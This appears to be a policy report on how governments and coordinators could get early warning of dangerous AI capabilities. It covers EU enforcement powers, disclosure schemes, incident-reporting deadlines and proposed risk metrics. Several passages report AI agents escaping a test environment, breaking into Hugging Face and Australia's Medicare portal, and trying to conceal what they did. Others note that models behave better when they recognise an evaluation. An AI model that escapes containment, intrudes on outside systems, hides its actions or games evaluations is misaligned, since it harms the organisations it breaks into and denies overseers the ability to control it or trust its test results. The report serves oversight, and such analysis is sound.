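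The White House added a voluntary testing framework in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that an executive order of 2 June required the framework and that officials met the deadline. The government wants to test advanced American models, before their public release, for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A White House official said that talks about the next steps had begun.

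Little else is known, because the government had not released the text when CBS News reported on it in September. Keeping individual test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. The government has less reason to hide the thresholds or the procedure that follows a bad result. Without knowing these, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework is an early-warning system or only a way for officials to learn about new models.

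### The EU's AI Office and Scientific Panel

The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024 as part of its own administration, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In 2025 the Commission put its staff at more than 125, but they include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and much of their work has nothing to do with testing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use the following powers over developers of general-purpose models, mainly through this office:

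- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with the law, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request for safeguards against a systemic risk requires an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

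Article 93 calls these measures "requests", but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

In early June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to two-year terms on a Scientific Panel that helps the AI Office. Their subjects include systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The experts serve in a personal capacity and can formally warn the office about a model.

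### A qualified alert step by step

The warning is called a qualified alert, and the European Commission's *Article 90* sets out the procedure.

First, the panel needs a reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class in Article 51. Suspicion is a low standard, which suits a warning, but a general worry about future models would not be concrete enough for the first ground.

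The second ground can cover models below the compute threshold, such as one that matches the coding agent's model but took much less computation to train. If a panel member noticed that model's results on hacking tests, the panel could alert the office.

Next, the panel writes down its reasons. An alert must contain at least:

- a point of contact at the model's provider
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
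- any other information the panel considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself.

The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may use its powers to assess the matter. It would normally begin with questions under Article 91 and could then carry out an evaluation and request safeguards or withdrawal. The AI Office must tell the Board about any such measure.

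The weakness of Article 90 is that the Commission "may" act on an alert but does not have to. Nor does it have to explain why it has not acted or meet any deadline. For example, the panel might learn about the coding agent's abilities 45 days before release. If the panel takes 15 days to write the alert, the AI Office takes five to inform the Board and send its questions, and the company has 20 to answer, five days remain for an evaluation. An alert does not suspend the release, so the company could put the agent on the market while the experts were still testing it.

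The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions about the panel's first work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It mentions no qualified alert, and the Commission has not announced one. The panel could still have issued one, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish alerts.

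### The AI Office's first enforcement

Within weeks, on 24 August, the office used its information powers to send formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about duties such as evaluation and incident reporting. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

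In a harder case, Rough recounts that agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. Anthropic also reported incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating both companies in October over agents that had hacked outside organisations, which raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

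The doubt comes from Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an escape during a test. The exemption doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, but lawmakers wrote that exception with planned trials in mind. However, according to the Act's recitals, developers of systemic-risk models should manage risks throughout a model's life. It would also be strange if a company had to report an agent that attacked a hospital the day after release but not one that did so the day before.

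The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October and later contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The European Commission has reported no finding against either company. The panel has thus influenced an investigation without issuing a qualified alert. It may work this way more often than through alerts, since an informal question is quicker to write than a reasoned alert.

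If the exemption covers these incidents, the office will have strong powers over models on the market and much weaker ones over models that companies use only internally. Article 93's power to withdraw a model would be of little use for internal models anyway, because they are not on the market.

### China's arrangements

The World Internet Conference lists Chinese rules for AI services on generative AI, labelling, human-like interaction and AI agents. The rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023. If a service offered to the public could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. The provider must also cooperate with inspections, including by explaining its training data and algorithms. In serious cases, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

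These powers are stronger than Britain's, but they were designed for different dangers. The official test requirements published in 2024 group 31 risks under headings such as banned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. No heading covers a model's ability to break into computer networks, so a chatbot could pass an assessment of its answers without anyone measuring that ability.

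Research institutes do more of the work on dangerous abilities. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models against its yellow and red lines, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains a safety benchmark. Official interest in early warning is also growing. In July 2026, the chair's statement from a Shanghai conference on global AI governance called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises.

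### Comparing governments' warning capacity

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which an earlier section introduced, also assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks. It uses 22 indicators and gives each country one of five tiers on each, from S at the top to D. Tiers S and A mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The indicators closest to an early-warning system produced these results:

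| Task | Share of countries in Tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Identify and monitor signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Respond to incidents and learn from them | About 40% |
| Test systems for dangers, including simulated attacks | Under 40% |
| Notify other countries and hold joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Report incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Limit risks and control deployment | About one-fifth |

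Of the 24 countries, 16 (two-thirds) have stable arrangements for monitoring risks and about five (one-fifth) have them for controlling deployment, so at least 11 have the first but not the second.

The assessment does not publish overall scores or rank countries. Some of its criteria can nevertheless be applied directly to the four governments above:

| Criterion | UK | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
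| Specialist body for frontier models | AISI | CAISI | AI Office | Research institutes |
| Assessment required by law | No | Not by federal law; California makes large developers publish summaries | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Yes, for many public services |
| Legal power to suspend or withdraw | None for frontier models | No specific federal power | Yes | Yes |

Britain probably has the best-resourced public testing team of the four, but it cannot act on the results without a company's consent. The EU has the strongest legal powers over dangerous models but has only begun to use them. Neither would clearly give better warnings, since Britain could detect a danger and fail to stop it, while the EU might not have adequately examined a model it has the power to stop.

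The World Internet Conference's method makes some of these differences hard to see. Researchers looked for public evidence of 130 specific facts, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting incidents. For indicators about practice, they required records of actual enforcement or exercises, which is stricter than counting laws. But a "no" means only that they found no public evidence, so secret work by a security agency would not count.

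The tier rules can also rank formal arrangements above technical expertise. On the indicator for coordination and regulation, a country with a coordinating body, an AI regulator and some official guidance reaches Tier A even if it employs nobody who can test a model, while a country with only an excellent safety institute gets Tier C. Only Tier S requires a safety institute. A high tier is therefore not evidence that a government would spot a dangerous model, though the rules may be reasonable for an indicator about coordination.

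The assessment counts EU laws separately for France, Germany and Italy, so a single AI Office can improve the results of three countries. Its evidence stops at 31 August 2026, so it covers the office's first requests but not the office's October investigation. The people involved also have an interest in the subject. The three co-leads are based at Renmin University, the Beijing institute and Cambridge, and the contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution. The assessment doesn't rank countries, which reduces the opportunity to favour one and makes it more useful for finding common weaknesses than for deciding which government is best prepared.

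### The dispute over who can stop a model

Two US draft laws from 2026 take very different approaches. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in.

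Anthropic circulated a more limited proposal in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws and let evaluators work without a licence. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

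The drafts disagree about who decides and what the government has to show. A test based on capability is close to one based on inherent risk. OpenAI has already placed Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks, so an official might argue that such a model qualifies for a shutdown even if its safeguards work well. A minister could also threaten a company for political reasons, and a court would be a valuable protection against that.

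A requirement of imminent risk has the opposite weakness, because early warnings are uncertain by nature and this standard would make them difficult to use. In the earlier example, a €5 million delay could avert a loss of €1 billion. If a specialist body put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, the delay would avert an expected loss of €100 million, twenty times its cost. Yet a judge might well decide that a 10% chance is not an imminent catastrophe.

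One compromise would be to let an agency order a short pause on the written advice of a specialist body. A court would have to approve any pause longer than, say, two weeks. A short pause is less disruptive than a ban, so weaker evidence can justify it. Neither the pause nor the two draft laws would do much about models whose weights people have already downloaded.

### A taskforce for evaluation standards

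Any power to stop a model depends on evidence that a company, a regulator and a judge can all understand. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, noted that the EU required evaluations of systemic-risk models although no standards existed to ensure their quality. They proposed a taskforce within the bodies that the AI Act created, which would set such standards and update them as risks changed. They wanted evaluations to have four properties:

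- Internal validity means that the result is correct for the conditions of the test. AISI's impossible cyber test lacked it, because failing to solve the task said nothing about the model's ability.
- External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. A model that behaves better when it recognises an evaluation undermines this.
- Reproducibility means that other evaluators can repeat the test and get the same result.
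- Portability means that other organisations can use the test on other models and in other settings.

These properties can conflict with secrecy. A test is easiest to reproduce when anyone can download it, but a developer can then train its model on the answers. A taskforce could publish the method but share the questions only with several approved bodies.

The Scientific Panel now advises on evaluation methods, so it could do some of this work. Its sixty experts, who serve two-year terms, can judge whether a standard is sound, but permanent engineers are needed to write and maintain tests for models that change every few months. The ordinary standards process is probably too slow, given the delays to the standards for high-risk AI. The taskforce is still a proposal. Until something like it exists, a developer asked to withdraw a model can dispute the quality of the test as well as the danger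 of the model.

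## How reports reach those who can act

A trustworthy test result still has to reach someone who can use it. If the coding agent's developer learns that the agent can break into well-protected networks, the developer can hold back the release but cannot repair the networks. Those belong to hospitals, banks and power companies that may never have heard of the agent.

### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

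*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed plan for such a channel. The researchers interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They define a dual-use capability as one that could seriously threaten security or public safety, though defenders may be able to use it too. They borrowed the idea of coordinated disclosure from cybersecurity, where a person who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before the public hears.

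The plan has three roles. Finders discover the ability. They may be the developer's own staff, hired testers, government evaluators or independent researchers. A coordinator, preferably a US government office, receives the reports, sorts them and passes on the important ones. Defenders act on those reports. They include government agencies, AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, and others, such as companies that make DNA to order.

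The plan was meant to close four gaps:

| Gap | Problem in 2024 | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Weak tests, and no agreement on which abilities are dangerous | Fund the US AI Safety Institute so that agencies can run or oversee tests |
| Reporting | Companies and researchers had good reasons to keep quiet | Legal protection and one clear place to report |
| Coordination | No federal office had the task and the staff to pass reports on | A coordinator set up by Congress |
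| Defence | Nobody clearly owned some risks, such as deception by AI models | A lead agency and a working group for each risk |

O'Brien and colleagues say that they do not try to close the first gap and assume that tests will improve. That is a large assumption, because models now often recognise when they are being tested.

Each working group would bring together agencies, companies and outside experts on one type of risk. The agency in charge of nuclear weapons, for example, might lead the group on AI and nuclear weapons. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the President and the National Security Council. The coordinator would handle risks that no one was clearly responsible for, such as a model that can copy itself, until someone better placed took over.

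The coordinator would be small. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version for lawmakers, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) put the first annual budget at $8 million, including $6 million for 15 staff. They expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies. They proposed putting the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, because it already received reports on AI models. The longer paper identified no obvious agency to host it. Companies might speak more freely to the AI Safety Institute, which had no power to punish them, while the cybersecurity agency CISA had more practice at passing warnings to industry.

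### From discovery to defence in a hypothetical case

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the plan with an invented case, which runs as follows:

1. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. It reports this directly to the coordinator.
3. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which leads the working group on cyber threats.
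4. CISA checks the result with its own testers, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile the developer guards the model more tightly.
5. Agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in several sectors so that the owners can repair them. Policymakers also impose security requirements on developers to prevent theft.
6. A year later, a hostile state has a similar model and attacks American infrastructure, with little effect.

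The fifth step is the best argument for the scheme because it uses the dangerous ability for defence. The case also depends on a good deal of luck, since the developer reports promptly, nothing leaks, the owners of old equipment install the repairs, and the hostile state needs a full year to catch up. If that state needed only four months, many of the repairs might not be finished.

According to the paper, defenders have time only while malicious people either don't know that the ability exists or can't get access to a model that has it. Theft of the model's weights or a competitor's release of an equally capable model could end that period overnight.

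### What became of the legal foundations

The plan relied on Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that set the 10^26 reporting threshold. The order also told the energy and homeland security departments to work on their own tests, and the plan's definition of a dual-use model came from it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned in June 2024 that the next administration might overturn the reporting rules.

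The paper had already described the order as a weak basis for a permanent system, because it relied on a power that officials had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. It called for Congress to pass a proper reporting law, which Congress has not done. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the paper's model for protecting companies that share information, lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it.

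The reporting that remains at federal level is mostly voluntary. Companies can still tell the government about a dangerous ability, and a contract can set out who may see the information and for what purpose. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggested such contracts as a fallback.

### Sorting reports by urgency

A coordinator with 15 staff can't treat every report as an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend adapting Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed for software flaws and that CISA now uses. They prefer it to a better-known system that scores flaws out of ten, because those scores mainly reflect technical severity and don't include a recommended action.

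SSVC is a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst asks whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how badly it could affect essential work and public well-being. The answers lead to one of four actions:

- **Track:** repair the flaw on the normal schedule.
- **Track\*:** do the same, but watch closely for changes.
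- **Attend:** involve supervisors and repair it sooner than normal.
- **Act:** involve the organisation's leaders and repair it as soon as possible.

An AI version would need different questions. Here is a simple invented one:

1. Could the ability seriously damage essential services or endanger lives? If not, Track.
2. If so, can the model use it without a skilled person's help? If not, Track\*.
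3. If so, can anyone outside the developer already use a model that has it? If not, Attend. If so, Act.

Suppose three reports about the coding agent arrive on the same morning.

| Report | Serious harm? | Works alone? | Outside access? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student finds that the released agent can spot a familiar type of flaw in practice programs | No | – | – | Track |
| The developer finds that an unreleased version can break into well-protected practice networks | Yes | Yes | No | Attend |
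| A cloud company finds a stolen copy of that version running on its computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Act |

The second and third reports concern the same ability, so a scheme based on capability would put both in the same risk class. The third is more urgent because someone outside the company already has the model. The coordinator would send the second report to the cyber working group that day and start planning repairs, but would telephone about the third.

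This tree also has a flaw. If the released agent could attack a power grid with an expert's help, the second question would put it in Track\*, even though hostile states employ plenty of experts. Asking about outside access before asking about skill would avoid this. A real scheme would need many trial cases to find such mistakes, and it would need to define its terms with numbers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one official may take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

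### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Lawmakers have since created several reporting duties, though most concern incidents rather than newly discovered abilities. Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

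| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
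| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

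Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show how they comply with the AI Act. Those that have not signed must still report serious incidents, but without fixed deadlines. The Act separately requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as the claims tool, generally within 15 days. This requirement will matter in practice once the high-risk classes take effect.

Some information about abilities reaches officials by other routes. Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, including test results, around the time of its release. Under SB 53, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The EU's Scientific Panel can issue a qualified alert. But none of these rules requires a developer to tell a power company, or anyone who could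 warn one, within days of finding that a model can attack power grids.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still applies. Overriding state laws would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and the draft bills that would do this, including Anthropic's, are still proposals.

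### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

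| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI has recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The agency has the email, but the prime minister's office does not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first figure is an upper limit, because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and may have found it earlier. If so, the days between discovery and 12 August belong in the second row.

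On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, publicly warned businesses and government bodies about an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Five weeks before the warning, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, but the government did not yet know. OpenAI later found the website breach in a review of billions of past agent runs.

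OpenAI sent its message to the wrong place, an address where members of the public can report security flaws, at 2.42 on a Thursday morning. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it in a routine check almost 36 hours later. They spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming that the flaw was real. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it gave notice unacceptable. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company also acknowledged it should have notified the government sooner.

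Counting from 12 August, three legal reporting deadlines would have passed at least two weeks before OpenAI's email: New York's 72 hours on 15 August, the EU Code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. But those reports would have gone to authorities in Albany, Brussels and Sacramento, and the deadlines would not have required anyone to forward them to Canberra. California's law would probably not have required a report, since its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk. In the EU, it is still unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during internal testing.

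A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also doesn't shorten the 54 days before discovery. It could even lengthen such delays by discouraging companies from looking, since they only have to report what they find. A duty to monitor agents while they work would address the longest delay in this case. Without that duty, a stricter deadline mostly burdens the companies that search their records carefully.

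*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and advises the government to consider mandatory reporting with time limits. It also finds that the government's procedures work well for malicious hacking but were not designed for an incident like this. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one website. In terms of the decision tree, they asked whether the flaw was real before asking whether an AI agent had exploited it unprompted. If they had asked the second question first, the email would have reached senior officials much sooner.

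An audit covered by iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that, of 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years, 117 reached the regulator at least 50 days after the agency knew about them. A different law covered those reports, but the delays suggest that a legal duty alone doesn't produce prompt reports.

In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". Legislation should follow in 2027, and the effect of the reporting requirement will depend largely on when the reporting period begins.

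### Too few reports and too many

Companies and their employees have several reasons to stay silent. Companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they feared leaks of trade secrets from government offices with poor security. A tester might also break the law by getting a model to reveal nuclear secrets, or by making a banned substance to prove that the model's recipe works. Many employees had signed agreements that forbade them to talk.

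A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much secrecy matters. Suppose a leaked report would cost the coding agent's developer $50 million in lost advantage, and the chance of a leak is 1%. Reporting then has an expected cost of $500,000. If the fine for silence is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, silence has an expected cost of only $200,000. Either of two changes would make reporting cheaper than silence. Lawmakers could raise the fine to $3 million, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $600,000. Or the coordinator could improve its security until the chance of a leak fell to 0.2%, which would lower the expected cost of reporting to $100,000.

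This supports the paper's advice that a coordinator should collect only the information it needs to sort reports. A power company needs to know which of its systems are at risk, but not how the developer trained the model. Similarly, SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. It also protects certain employees who report dangers. Confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether officials acted on a report, so a coordinator should at least publish how many reports it received and how quickly it handled them.

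Independent researchers have other reasons to keep quiet. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a 34-author proposal from 2025 for reporting flaws in AI systems more generally. Many researchers don't know what to report or to whom, and a company's terms of service may seem to forbid the research. Some tell only one developer about a flaw that also affects competitors' models. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and want a central office to send each report to everyone affected. They also criticise companies that offer only an email address for reports. The Medicare case shows the same weakness at a government agency, where the report came from an AI company.

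The coordinator could also receive too many reports. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to over-report if the definition of a dangerous ability is vague and they could be liable for leaving something out. They cite the CyberTipline, the US hotline for online child sexual abuse, which has struggled to manage its reports. At 1,000 reports a year, each of the coordinator's 15 staff would handle 67, or about one every four working days. At 20,000, each would handle more than five a day, and a serious report, such as one about the stolen copy of the coding agent, might wait behind a hundred about minor problems such as rude chatbots.

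The proposed remedies are standard forms, agreed thresholds and an electronic signature that moves reports from known senders to the front of the queue. The signature is the least convincing remedy because it would delay reports from unknown researchers, even when they have discovered something important. In Canberra, it would have saved only a few days out of 92. Under-reporting looks like the more serious problem at present, because an office that receives too many reports can hire more people or tighten its form, but it can't act on reports it never receives.

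### The PHP flaws and the choice between private and public warnings

Coordinated disclosure depends on temporary secrecy. In October 2026, that secrecy failed for PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had audited PHP with the help of OpenAI and Google models and privately reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), but word had already leaked. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites were fixed, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. In Australia, several government websites went offline for urgent repairs.

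By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. Perhaps the quick response prevented it or few attackers were ready. The case still shows how AI has made vague rumours more dangerous, because people can use it to help look for a serious flaw as soon as they know one exists.

A secret is more likely to leak when more organisations know it. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking it in any week, independently of the others. If five organisations know, the chance that the secret lasts four weeks is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If fifty know, it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The 2024 proposal lists the ability to send a report to a whole working group at once as an advantage, but doing so raises the risk of a leak. The coordinator could reduce the risk by telling only the lead agency at first, and telling other members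 when they have something to do.

But private warnings cannot protect people who don't receive them, and no coordinator could have quietly contacted the owners of most of the world's websites. Public warnings reach them and also put pressure on a slow company or agency. Longpre and Appel propose informing the public after a set period, which the central office can extend while repairs continue. That seems right as long as the office can also shorten the period, because once attackers know about a flaw, further secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it.

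This pattern fits AI abilities less well because there may be no fix to wait for. The owners of a network can fix a flaw in an afternoon, but no single update protects them from an agent that can find new ones. A public warning with practical advice may therefore be useful quite early, while details that would help an attacker stay private for much longer.

### The US–China channel

Some warnings have to cross borders, and few governments have a procedure for that. O'Brien and colleagues suggested sharing reports with close allies first, and using broader agreements to reassure rivals. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen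 in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). There are no publicly known uses of the channel, or rules about which incidents belong in it or how soon a government must report them.

Its most valuable use would probably be to prevent a misunderstanding. Suppose the coding agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials might well take the break-in for an American intelligence operation, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. But they might not believe it, because a government that had launched an attack could tell the same story. Technical evidence, such as the agent's activity records, would make the explanation more credible but would also reveal something about how the agent works.

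A communication channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. Regular exercises and small, routine reports would give officials on both sides practice using the channel before a crisis.

The US government also can't pass on incidents it doesn't know about. OpenAI took almost three months to tell a friendly government about the Medicare breach, and no general federal law requires American developers to report such incidents to their own government. If the portal had been Chinese, the Chinese government might have found the intruding agent first and used the channel to ask about it when American officials had never heard of it.

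## Linking risk scores to required safeguards across the industry

A coordinator that receives reports from every large AI company can notice when several companies' systems are becoming more dangerous in the same way, which reviews of single models can easily miss. Suppose ten companies each run an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero. If the agents share one flaw and there is a 1% chance that somebody triggers it, the chance that all ten fail together is also 1%. A reviewer who looked at only one agent would find the same 1% risk in both cases.

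Flaws shared by several AI models are a realistic concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that even separately developed models may have the same weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested the effect of shared weaknesses in simulated financial markets. When the information was misleading, markets with AI agents had a tracking error five to seven times the baseline because the agents failed together. Using models from more providers did not address the main cause. The effect could be weaker or stronger in real markets.

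A careful customer cannot solve the problem alone. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a firm cannot see how many others depend on the same model, and its own controls do not reduce that dependence.

### Mehta's two layers

Bank regulators faced a similar problem in 2008, when banks that had each passed their own checks got into trouble at the same time. They responded with macroprudential rules, which protect the financial system as a whole. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes similar rules for AI. The paper presents a design and contains no experiments.

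The scheme covers only the systems that AI companies use internally for research, testing and production. Few laws apply to these systems, and they often include the most capable models, which companies tend to use themselves before releasing them. A second phase would extend the scheme to public releases.

In the first layer, finders send reports through a coordinator to defenders, as in the 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and that CAISI evaluate them, though neither agency can currently require companies to report. Four working groups would respond, one each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. The second layer uses each system's risk scores to determine its required safeguards. Both layers borrow from Basel III, the international banking rules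 written after the 2008 financial crisis.

| Basel III mechanism | Purpose in banking | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | More capital for riskier assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier systems |
| Surcharge for important banks | Extra capital where a failure would spread | Strictest rules for companies whose failure would spread |
| Countercyclical buffer | Extra capital when credit grows too fast | Extra safeguards when AI abilities grow fast |
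| Public disclosure | Standard figures that outsiders can compare | Published compute use, test results and incident counts |
| Living wills | Plans for winding up a failing bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at central banks | Independent checks on banks' figures | Government engineers who can check companies' claims |

### The three measures

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

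ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 (a model that cannot act) to 1 (the most autonomous system in the industry). R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

CRTH = the sum, over all evaluators, of hours × independence × access.

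Independence is at most 1. Access is 1.0 for evaluators who can examine the model's internal workings, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those with a generous allowance of queries, and 0.2 for those with only ordinary queries. Mehta also wants to give more weight to skilled evaluators, but the formula has no term for skill.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1. A standard set of tests measures how consistently the model refuses harmful requests, follows its rules and uses its tools with restraint, including under attack and in unfamiliar situations. Mehta gives no formula for combining the results into a single score. The score could be misleadingly high for a model that recognises the tests.

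### Model X

Mehta applies the measures to an invented research agent called Model X. The thresholds and access weights in the example are illustrative, so a pilot would have to find real values.

Model X has an effective training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's production systems. The point estimate is

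3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The scheme uses the upper ends of the ranges instead, so that a company which reveals little gets a higher score:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵.

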